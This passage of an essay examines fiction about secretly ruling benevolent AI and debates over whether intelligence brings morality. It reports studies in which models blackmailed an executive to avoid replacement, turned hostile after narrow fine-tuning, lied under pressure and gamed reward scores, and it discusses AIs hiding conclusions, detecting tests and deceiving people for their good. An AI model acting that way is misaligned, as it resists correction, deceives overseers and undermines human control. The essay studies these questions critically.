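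Boucher and McAvan could answer that they are describing what Jameson called a "political unconscious", which readers share without knowing it. They may be right, but then their theory would fit a leader's silence about Special Circumstances as well as an open endorsement, and nothing a leader said could count against it.

The excuse also fits the novels badly. Special Circumstances interferes with other societies after the Culture has become rich and safe. It doesn't make the Culture's own people suffer to bring utopia about. Schiller notes that Banks never shows how the Culture came into being or what people gave up for it, so the books contain no period of harm that later abundance makes up for. Schiller speculates that billionaires may recognise themselves in the Culture because it goes to war and has something like a CIA, but allows that Musk may just like lasers and spaceships.

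Still, Boucher and McAvan are probably right that the series gives these leaders a convenient way to talk about the future. Even a chief executive who has learned nothing from Special Circumstances can mention the Culture to evoke a world of plenty under kindly machines, without explaining who would control the machines on the way there.

### The Culture as a dystopia

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, readers debated a more radical interpretation, in which the Culture is bad for its own citizens too. The critic who proposed it set out to read the series against its obvious meaning. Most of the novels follow people who belong to the Culture or work for it, so the critic accepted these characters' claims about the Culture only when events in the books confirmed them.

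The author argues that the Culture's citizens vary less than people on Earth do, although they come from several species. They include no obvious sociopaths, and the Culture hires outsiders like Zakalwe when it needs one. Nobody uses its machines to raise an army of clones. The author concludes that the Minds must control the population, through very subtle propaganda or, more likely, genes. Jacobs had already noticed similar evidence. The Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how people think, and in *The Player of Games* a drone sees Gurgeh's personality change when he stops speaking it.

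The second claim is that the Minds have permanently locked in their founders' values. The Minds differ greatly in personality but hardly at all in their basic morals. Other superintelligences in the novels don't share those morals, so intelligence alone can't account for the agreement. A Mind that drifts slightly becomes an "Eccentric", and if one goes badly wrong the others destroy it. On this reading, the Minds have no reliable way to make new Minds good, and they keep order by watching one another and having more weapons than any rebel. Lock-in would also explain why the Culture refuses to Sublime when other civilisations of its age do.

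One reader objected that any lasting society needs some fixed values, since even "live and let live" is a value many people reject. Another reader thought removing sociopathy from the gene pool would be an improvement. A Hacker News commenter said the novels show the Culture only the way a James Bond film shows England, because Banks wrote about the exciting exceptions. The Culture also lets dissenting factions leave, as some did over the Idiran War.

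The third claim is that the use of human agents is a pretence. The Minds could build artificial bodies that would do the work better than any human in the books, so Special Circumstances must exist for show or to keep restless people occupied. *Excession* gives this some support. Special Circumstances sends a human diplomat on a mission with a false purpose because a ship whose help it needs wants him aboard, for reasons to do with a woman he left decades earlier.

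The simplest explanation for the Minds' use of human agents is that Banks needed human characters. The dystopian reading rules this out by treating everything in the books as a fact about their world, so it counts storytelling conveniences as evidence against the Minds. But Banks's own explanation to Smith, that missions give the Culture's people something to feel good about, is close to the charge. If the Minds could do the work without the agents, the agents are partly there for their own benefit. That might matter to Zakalwe, who loses armies and is beheaded in the Culture's service.

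## Whether greater intelligence brings benevolence

Banks's Minds lie and sometimes make terrible mistakes, but they nearly always mean well, and most of the appeal of being ruled by them depends on that. Banks gave reasons other than intelligence for their kindness, though it is easy to assume that intelligence explains it.

### Banks's own reasons

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks wrote that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers. If they didn't refuse, he thought it "quite possible" that they would help further the aims of the civilisation they came from, and he suggested that software design could improve the odds.

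The Culture's abundance is one reason to expect its AIs to be benevolent. Banks argued that where nothing is scarce, people have little reason to steal. Nobody needs to exploit thinking machines either, because machines too simple to be conscious can do the factory work, and conscious ones supervise only where they would enjoy it. The AIs therefore have no grievance against humans and little to gain by taking things from them.

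Upbringing helps too. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed the new AIs. They design these AIs to want to live, to want to experience and understand things, and to enjoy thinking. Both machines and humans learn throughout their lives that others no less worthy than themselves are suffering elsewhere. The few AIs that turn out badly can choose a redesign, a more limited role or a restricted exile.

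Banks also asked why an AI would want to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. "Where is the fun in that?" he wrote. He thought any self-respecting AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring.

Banks's point about scarcity is an argument that readers can apply to real societies, but he mostly stipulates the rest. Boredom deters only a mind that can get bored, and the Minds can because other AIs designed them to want new experiences. Even the argument about scarcity depends on design, because only someone with limited wants can have enough. Banks calculated that the matter in a planet like Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, two and a half times the Culture's population. The Culture builds its Orbitals from loose debris instead, and Banks calls taking a planet apart "delinquent". An AI that wanted as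 many inhabitants as possible, or as much as possible of anything else, would have a reason to take planets apart.

Banks's line about humans as passengers, pets and parasites makes the Minds' kindness harder to explain. A ship can run without humans, so its Mind must keep them because it likes having them or thinks it should. Banks wrote that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not", and that the same is true of AIs. He doesn't claim that the Minds discovered a duty to humans by reasoning. As far as he explains their kindness at all, he attributes it to how older AIs made and taught them, so people who credit it to intelligence alone are not following him.

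### The argument from moral knowledge

Some philosophers argue that we should expect a superintelligence to be good because of its intelligence, whatever its upbringing. Everyday experience lends this some support. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as a striking exception. But people share evolved feelings about one another that a machine may lack, so a pattern among scientists may not hold for AIs.

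Dung credits a stricter version to Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. It has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this moral realism.
2. A good enough reasoner can discover these truths, perhaps as it can discover truths of mathematics.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it. Philosophers call this moral internalism.

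If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and be moved to do it, even if its designers wanted something else. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts this, saying that an AI that is a "genuine moral agent" adopts objective values "regardless of whether this is what human designers want." Assuming that the AI is a genuine moral agent takes a lot for granted, because the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would act on its moral conclusions. Supporters of the argument may also be wrong about morality, in which case a perfectly moral AI might do things that horrify them.

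The premises have substantial support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

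*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises another argument that moral knowledge leads to caring, made by the philosopher David Pearce. He thinks pain and pleasure directly reveal what is bad and good, so an advanced AI that could examine its own pain and pleasure would learn the moral facts. This helps explain why the knowledge would motivate the AI, since anyone in pain already wants it to stop. But the AI would have to be able to feel pain, and to move from caring about its own pain to caring about other people's, which human torturers don't do.

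### Petersen's paperclip maker

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argued that a superintelligence might become ethical even if it started with a silly goal. He used Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

Petersen pointed out that the goal of making paperclips is too vague to program. Somebody would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has used up all the paper. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal was.

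In one method Bostrom discusses, the AI weights many possible goals by how likely each is to be the right one. Suppose it is 70 percent sure that only usable clips count and 30 percent sure that any bent wire does. A plan to make a million useless wires would score 300,000 and one to make 500,000 usable clips would score 500,000, so the AI would make the clips.

But it isn't obvious how anyone can learn a final goal, one they pursue for its own sake. If the AI corrects its goal because the goal fails some deeper standard, meeting that standard was its real goal. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answered that the AI could try to make all its goals and beliefs fit together without treating any as fixed. He thought people do something similar when they work out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to care more about warmth and company than money.

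Petersen then argued that the AI would take other people's goals into account. To carry out a long plan, it must rely on its future self to share its aims. Software can be copied and split, so the AI would see little difference between a future self and a descendant that carried on its project. It would also see itself as carrying on its designers' project, and would want a goal they would recognise. If its designer was a mad scientist, it would notice that she too was carrying on projects that other people had begun. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thought was plausibly the same as ethical reasoning.

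The weakest part of Petersen's argument is its appeal to the designers' intentions. A woman may know that her parents had her to take over the farm and still not want to farm. Unlike her, Petersen's AI doesn't yet know what it wants, so its designers' intentions are useful evidence. But they are evidence of what the designers wanted, and the AI needs some reason to care about that. Software that can copy itself also blurs the line between its copies much more than the line between a program and a person.

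Petersen admitted that his argument fails for an AI whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making a precise shape from a particular alloy. He also noted that a chain of plausible claims is much less plausible than any one of them. For example, six independent claims that are each 82 percent likely have only about a 30 percent chance of all being true. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He thought this was high enough to affect how much money to spend on AI safety, but he still urged great caution.

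### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

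Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so his thesis does not rule out moral truths, or even a superintelligence that knows them. He had already written in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motives.

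Bostrom mainly rejects the claim that knowing what is right is enough to make a superintelligence do it. He draws some support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have a desire strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs. It might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it needed to grasp the moral facts fully, in which case the second premise would fail. Or its mind might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

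The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Bostrom says such a man may be irrational but could still be highly intelligent. Petersen borrows a reply from the philosopher Sharon Street, who points out that the man will change his mind when Tuesday comes. To keep to his plan, he might have to hire thugs to drag him to the operating table. An odd goal can therefore interfere with planning, but the paperclip maker has no such conflict because it always wants paperclips.

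Dung thinks the strict argument fails even if internalism is true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and not care about any of it. An internalist will say that she uses moral words without sincerely judging anything to be wrong. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will conclude that it didn't mean what it said, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

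Some philosophers reply that a superintelligence could at least reconsider its goals, since people can. Dung agrees that it could, but says it would normally have no motive to change them. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it came to value something else, which would be a bad result according to its current goal.

Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both in theory and as physical machines. This leaves open which of these agents people are likely to build. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suspects that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If he is right, an AI with good general intelligence would usually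 acquire some morality too.

Dung's evidence against this comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to maximise a score set by its trainers. AIs can become very good at maximising all sorts of scores, including pointless ones. Some AIs that play video games have learned to collect points indefinitely by going round in circles instead of playing properly. Dung admits that nobody knows whether training on almost any score could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs.

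### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of several essays about his own mistakes, Yudkowsky recalls being told as a young man that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was plainly false, since a chimpanzee can't understand even a simple puzzle about cooperation, so it seemed to him at the time that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality."

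By 1997 he had an argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, that building a superintelligence was right. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility can't count for or against any choice. If life has a meaning, humans seem unable to find it and need a superintelligence to find it for them. If *p* is the chance that life has a meaning and *d* is the amount by which building the machine would improve things in that case, the expected benefit is *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is positive for any *p* above zero, provided that *d* is positive.

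He had only assumed that *d* was positive. A superintelligence that discovered the meaning of life and ignored it could make *d* enormously negative. He later wrote that he had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, which is an extreme form of the third premise of the argument from moral knowledge. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he adds that he once expected even an empty mind to see a duty to think about morality. He then realised that thinking means running a particular computation, which an empty mind doesn't have.

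Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky on a mailing list in December 1998. He was willing to suppose that a superintelligence would recognise good and bad, but thought its motives were a separate question. He wanted designers to give it strong moral drives that placed a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted the AI to look for correct moral answers rather than start with a particular set. He warned that a careless rule about survival could keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. When Bostrom added that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to them, Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be immoral.

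By 2001, when he proposed the Sysop, Yudkowsky favoured designing a Friendly AI as a precaution but did not yet know whether a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traces the decisive change to a science fiction story he later tried to write, which involved a mindless physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He had previously contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. Adding the invented effect made him see that all three steered the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process. He then saw that someone could make such a process steer towards any outcome, and that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity.

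On the four-step scale of influence, the story was the source of a concept. His argument doesn't depend on it, because anyone can see that a process may steer towards an outcome without caring about people. The story was his own unfinished work, and its plot device had no goodwill. Writing it helped him stop believing that greater intelligence brings benevolence by default, though one might expect a taste for science fiction to encourage that belief.

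One reader, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become one when they modify themselves. This is a good objection to treating the paperclip maker as the normal case, but it doesn't restore the guarantee Yudkowsky once believed in. By 2016, Yudkowsky was writing that "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false," in a summary of his position that Caplan (2016) quoted. Bryan Caplan, an economist who doubted Yudkowsky's warnings about AI, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest "jargony".

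### How current models behave

We can at least use today's AI models to check whether moral knowledge tends to come with general ability. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper sceptical of some arguments about dangerous AI, describes asking a language model whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. Many older warnings imagined an AI causing disaster because it misunderstood what people meant by an instruction, and answers like this make that failure look less likely. But an AI could give the same answer without caring about anyone, and one that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

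*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. Its researchers used a language model to sort 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction by why a machine made a problematic decision. The most common reasons were misunderstanding instructions (14.8 percent), utilitarian calculation (14.6 percent) and conflicting goals (11.9 percent), while lack of empathy accounted for 0.5 percent. The researchers thought their data seemed to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because a modern model showed a good grasp of ethics and human intentions when given the paperclip scenario. That result is compatible with the thesis, since Bostrom allows for an AI that understands ethics perfectly but has other goals. One well-behaved AI also can't show that a badly behaved one is impossible.

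Evidence about conduct is more mixed. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Simon Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that the more capable AI models now in use tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to expensive safety training, and say that a capable model without it doesn't show the same agreement.

Three studies from 2025 fit that explanation:

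- For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then put pressure on them to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.
- For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure computer code without warning the user. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions on unrelated subjects about 20 percent of the time, and sometimes declared that AIs should enslave humans. Before the retraining it gave no such answers to those questions.
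- For *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 models control of email at an invented company. In one test, the model learned from messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Some models noted that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway.

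The blackmail test was artificial, because the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the percentages apply only to the models tested. But the retraining result is hard to explain if intelligence determines conduct, because 6,000 samples of bad code are unlikely to have erased what GPT-4o had learned about morality.

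These models are still poor guides to a superintelligence. They picked up human moral ideas from an enormous amount of human writing, and a superintelligence might learn in some other way. It might also recognise when it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test would tell us little. An internalist can add that a language model isn't making a sincere judgement when it calls blackmail unethical. That may be true, but the same could be said of a superintelligence.

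People often infer goodness from intelligence. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI, read that a breakthrough had rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality, and rated it again. Those who read about greater intelligence then rated the AI as more moral, and also as more dangerous. The researchers point out that people may be roughly right about current AIs for the wrong reason, and could be badly wrong if companies cut back on safety training. The results may help explain why readers so easily accept the Minds, which can fairly be described as both better and more dangerous than we are.

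### Kindness and deception

Even if intelligence did make an AI kind, the AI would not necessarily guide people in secret. To do so, it would also have to judge that deceiving people is compatible with their good. Hiding its rule may do no harm if a good life is simply a pleasant one and people are happier not knowing. But if a good life includes understanding one's situation and making real decisions about it, the hiding does harm even when everything else goes well. Two superintelligences could care about people equally and disagree about whether secret rule harms them.

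Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be good because it will discover moral truths can't assume that it will behave like Special Circumstances. Philosophers disagree about when lying is permissible, and Kant thought it was wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim. If he was right, and if people and machines that know what is right are motivated to do it, a superintelligence would never lie to us for our own good. Petersen's AI, which tries to reconcile everyone's goals, would find that many people want peace and long lives but don't want to be deceived about who governs them. It would have to decide how much honesty to give up for peace and long lives.

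In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a beneficial superintelligence that would set up better rules for the world before "fading into the background", as unobtrusive as the laws of nature, until nobody needed it any more. His reason was that people are happier when they steer their own lives, though he thought he should not build this preference into an AI. Such an AI would not need to deceive anyone, since people could study its rules as they study the laws of nature. But if people would feel more in control without knowing that the rules had an author, the AI would have a reason to hide out of concern for their happiness.

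Designers could train an AI to be honest, much as Bostrom wanted in 1998 to build in moral drives, but they would run the risk Yudkowsky warned him about, that a rule may have consequences they didn't foresee. If they let the AI work out for itself whether it should be honest, they may never learn what it decided, because an AI that concluded it should deceive people would have a reason to hide that conclusion.

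## What a story can and cannot show about a hidden benevolent AI

Novelists usually tell readers what a secretive machine decided and why, but people living under a real one would have nobody to tell them. Yudkowsky objected more broadly to treating fiction as a guide to the future. He first named the mistake in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

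### Stories as evidence

More than half the time, when Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, people asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. When he objected, some defended the comparison by saying that nobody claims the films are true and that science fiction writers have already put some thought into the future. Yudkowsky answered that people can reason badly without believing anything false.

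A novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can say "I don't know" or assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 percent. Nobody would read a whole novel like that, so a writer picks one course of events and fills in details down to the colour of a character's earrings. A short label such as "*The Matrix*" then makes hundreds of guesses feel like one idea.

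He measured the problem in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a possibility. Suppose the odds against some detailed scenario are 2^100 to 1. Ninety-eight bits would reduce them to 4 to 1 against, and seven more would make them 32 to 1 in favour, or about 97 percent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find which possibility deserves attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped that step. The hundred bits are illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any detailed scenario.

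Stories also limit the questions people ask about AI. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, as if those were the only possibilities. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies, so people ask who will win instead of how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on the way it starts out.

Finally, people remember invented events as if they were precedents. When someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if recalling a real war. Yudkowsky caught himself making a similar mistake. In a discussion of brain implants, somebody cited a character from a Vinge novel who had advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the man did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge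 chose to depict the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

### The same mistake with kindly machines

Yudkowsky hardly discusses benevolent rulers in the essay, but citing the Culture in reply to *The Terminator* only adds a second story. *The Terminator* leads people to ask who will win, while novels about kindly rulers lead them to ask whether they would like to live there, or whether a wise machine may lie to people for their good. Both of these latter questions assume that the machine is wise.

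The needs of a plot also distort these stories. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots. In stories about hidden guardians, someone usually has to reveal the secret, because a secret that nobody ever discovers makes a poor plot. Calvin explains the Machines, Karellen gives a final speech, and Banks tells the reader in the last lines who has been narrating. As a result, readers see only hidden rulers whose actions are explained, and the explanation is usually a fairly decent one.

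Arguments about hidden benevolent AI also use invented precedents. "The Minds keep one another in line" describes what Banks wrote, not how real AIs behave. Yudkowsky also mocked the related habit of arguing from imaginary evidence. His example is someone who treats the gold he would surely find at the rainbow's end as proof of his view. Defending secret rule by saying that a guardian AI's record would surely vindicate it is much the same.

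He thought the worst effect of borrowed stories was that people stop using their own imaginations. This may be why Amodei used an invented empire, instead of a real one from history, to show decent values winning a contest in a hostile setting.

### A worked example

The label "hidden benevolent AI" covers at least five separate conditions. The AI needs:

1. enough power to steer the world,
2. good values,
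3. a correct view of what is good for people,
4. secrecy that lasts, and
5. values that stay the same.

Suppose each of the five conditions has a 0.7 chance of being met. Nobody has measured these chances, so the figures only illustrate the method. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. If the chance of lasting secrecy is only 0.3, the chance of meeting all five falls to 0.7^4 × 0.3, or about 7 percent.

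A hidden AI has to keep its secret year after year, so the chance that it stays hidden could easily become low. With a 1 percent risk of exposure each year, that chance is about 0.7 after 35 years and 0.3 after 120.

In the original example, the chance of an AI that is both powerful and hidden is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. Only 0.7^3 of those cases, about a third, also meet the other three conditions. In the remaining two thirds, people live under a powerful secret ruler that is flawed in some way, such as having bad values or a mistaken idea of happiness. Making an AI stronger or better at hiding would raise the chances of a good ruler and a flawed one in the same proportion.

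The conditions almost certainly affect one another, though. Suppose they all depend on how well the builders understand what they are doing, and the builders are equally likely to be excellent or poor. If each condition has a 0.95 chance of being met with excellent builders and a 0.45 chance with poor ones, its average chance is still 0.7. But the chance that all five are met becomes (0.95^5 + 0.45^5) / 2, or about 40 percent.

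Dependence can also lower the total. An AI with good values and a correct view of human good might refuse to deceive anyone. If it would keep its secret in only a fifth of the cases where the other four conditions hold, the total is 0.7^4 × 0.2, or about 5 percent. In principle, five conditions that each have a 0.7 chance could all hold anywhere from 0 to 70 percent of the time. The lower limit is zero because each condition fails in 30 percent of cases, and five sets of failures that size can together cover every case.

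Yudkowsky distrusts this way of reasoning. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he criticised the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and arrived at 2 percent. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage if he had already passed the earlier ones, since passing those would have meant Trump was stronger than Silver had thought.

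Yudkowsky added that people choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages. Three more conditions at 0.7 would cut the 17 percent to 6. People also forget that several routes may lead to the same result. A benevolent AI doesn't have to hide, for instance, and dropping the secrecy condition raises the example's 17 percent to 24. However the conditions depend on one another, a benevolent AI that hides can't be more likely than a benevolent AI of any kind.

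Others defended the method. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there used it all the time. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses the claim that people make the opposite error, failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. Readers of Asimov or Banks probably risk this error more than Silver's, because the conditions have all been met by the time the story opens.

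### Wei Dai on insight

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, agreed that fiction can't provide much evidence, but thought it could provide insight. His main example of an insight was a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given some probability. A perfect reasoner would need no insights, because it would already have considered every hypothesis and worked out what followed from each. People have limited time to think, so a novel can help them. Dai said that insights from one work of fiction published in 1992 had greatly influenced his life.

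Dai and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky objects that a story draws people's attention to a possibility they have no reason to single out. Dai's reply works only if the possibility turns out to deserve attention, and people have to establish that without the story. They still disagree about whether novelists choose possibilities well enough to be worth the distraction. In the comments, one reader thought that in a sane world people would ask directly what could happen, not what would suit an entertaining story. Another agreed, but said that most people would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

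Dai wondered whether people could learn to pick out insights and ignore the distractions. One commenter had apparently done this with *Terminator 2*. The film's killer robot gave them an early idea of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently, but they didn't believe a real one would behave like the robot. They pointed out that a real one could simply have sent a nuclear bomb.

A rough test of an idea from a story is to restate it without the characters and see whether anything still supports it. The claim that an adviser can govern people who ignore its advice, if it accounts for their disobedience, passes because anyone can check the arithmetic of the steel orders. The claim that such a machine will be kind fails because only Asimov's plot supports it.

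Readers can also learn about themselves. In *Learning from counterfactuals*, published on LessWrong in 2020, Gyrodiot wrote that reactions to disasters that never happened still inform real decisions. A reader who feels cheated on Gurgeh's behalf at the end of *The Player of Games* has learned that a good outcome isn't enough for her. Her reaction is good evidence about her values, but not about how machines will behave.

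### Fiction as moral argument

Yudkowsky later defended using fiction for this kind of purpose. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, a 2009 post, he called *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid as well as powerful argument against slavery, because it made readers feel the suffering of slaves, and human morality depends on that sympathy. He also thought abstract arguments were easier to abuse than stories, since it is easier to claim that slavery is good for the slave than to write a believable story in which it is.

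*The Player of Games* poses a problem for that claim. In the novel, deceiving a man gives him the greatest experience of his life. Banks was a skilled enough novelist to make this believable without the premise having to be true.

Yudkowsky was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who had objected that a good writer can change readers' moral beliefs by choosing which dilemmas they consider and in what order. Hanson saw no reason to think the new beliefs would be better, and preferred the explicit arguments of academic philosophers. His complaint about novelists resembles the one about Special Circumstances, which also influences people by arranging what they see.

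Yudkowsky admitted that authors can rig the consequences, for example by giving their own beliefs to the heroes and making other beliefs lead to disaster. He was also wary of publishing long stories about the future, because a story can't depict uncertainty and some readers will remember it as if it had happened.

The choice of viewpoint can also bias readers. In a debate over whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people, Armstrong posted a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky replied that the proper answer would be an equally unimaginable number of stories about dust specks. Asimov gives little space to the managers who lose their posts, while Banks spends a whole novel with Zakalwe. Readers who object more to the Culture's meddling than to the Machines' may be reacting to this difference in coverage.

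### Armstrong on Orwell

Armstrong (2013), in *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, applied Yudkowsky's charge to a much more respectable book, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He called the novel brilliant and useful, but thought it had led people to assume that dictatorship is permanent. Orwell's torturer describes a boot stamping on a human face "forever", and Armstrong had heard people argue, and had argued himself, that countries can enter dictatorship but not leave it.

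Armstrong found little support for this in history. Robespierre's own government removed him, and the Terror lasted less than a year. The worst excesses of Stalinism ended with Stalin. Armstrong conceded that better surveillance might change things, and that a world government would have no better-run neighbours to embarrass it, which was also one of Bostrom's worries about a singleton.

One commenter objected that Orwell had described how a particular regime might last, not how every dictatorship would. Another pointed out that people pick Stalin and Mao as examples because they were extreme, so their successors were likely to be milder whatever the system. Tyrannies also don't reliably improve with time, since Stalin's rule got significantly worse ten or twenty years after the revolution.

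Asimov made a similar assumption, but an optimistic one. At the end of "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin declares that people can avoid all conflicts for all time. History is weaker evidence against her claim than against Orwell's "forever", because most of Armstrong's examples changed when a ruler died or lost power, and a machine might do neither. An AI's values could therefore last much longer than a dynasty. But this applies to bad values as well as good ones, and anyone who gives "stable values" a high probability in the worked example has to base it on what is known about machines.

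### Novels as thought experiments

Philosophers often use invented cases, so they can hardly object to a story just because it is invented. Currie notes in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* that most people think we can learn from fiction even though we know most of it is false. He asks how we learn from it, since we don't do so by believing its content.

De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) compare speculative fiction with thought experiments in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*. They open with Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), in which scientists run a simulated world for market research and the conscious people inside don't know they are simulated. Readers of both novels and thought experiments imagine how something would turn out, but novels draw them in further and move them more. De Smedt and De Cruz think a novel's length, emotion and seemingly irrelevant details let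 readers judge the consequences of a philosophical idea better than a thought experiment does.

*Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* argues that the comparison between novels and thought experiments fails because a thought experiment has to exclude irrelevant details, while a novel is full of them. A novel should therefore bias people more than a thought experiment would. To test whether deceiving Gurgeh was wrong in *The Player of Games*, for example, someone would keep the deception and change the mission's target, perhaps from Azad to a dull and mildly unfair republic. In Banks's novel, Azad's rulers enjoy watching torture, so a reader who approves of the mission may just be glad that they lost.

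Details can also correct a thought experiment that is too simple. In *Use of Weapons*, secret intervention includes an army that Zakalwe's employers meant to be defeated. A one-sentence description of secret intervention that saves more lives than it takes would leave out these soldiers as irrelevant, and it sounds acceptable. But the soldiers are the people harmed. Readers can combine the strengths of stories and thought experiments by asking which details, if different, would change their verdict.

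### What the three works make clear

Several ideas in the stories survive that kind of test, because people can support them without the plot:

- Advice can amount to rule. Nobody has to obey Asimov's Machines, and they govern anyway. An inspector who checked only that an AI had no authority to give orders would miss this.
- People can lose their purpose without coming to any harm. Clarke's comfortable humans create very little, and Gurgeh is bored before Special Circumstances finds him. Yudkowsky built his objection to the Culture on this point.
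- Well-meant steering has victims, and they are often people with no part in the decision. Billions of Chelgrians died in a war that the Culture started by trying to free them from a caste system.
- Good treatment is weak evidence of good intentions. The Overlords are kind for a century while they prepare humanity for its end. If a ruler with a hidden purpose would behave exactly as well as a sincere one until the last moment, a hundred years of kindness should not change anybody's estimate of which it is. Someone who began 70 percent sure that the Overlords were sincere should still be 70 percent sure.
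- Secrecy spreads to those who practise it. The Minds behind the war in *Excession* have to deceive other Minds, and Sma employs Zakalwe for years without knowing who he is.

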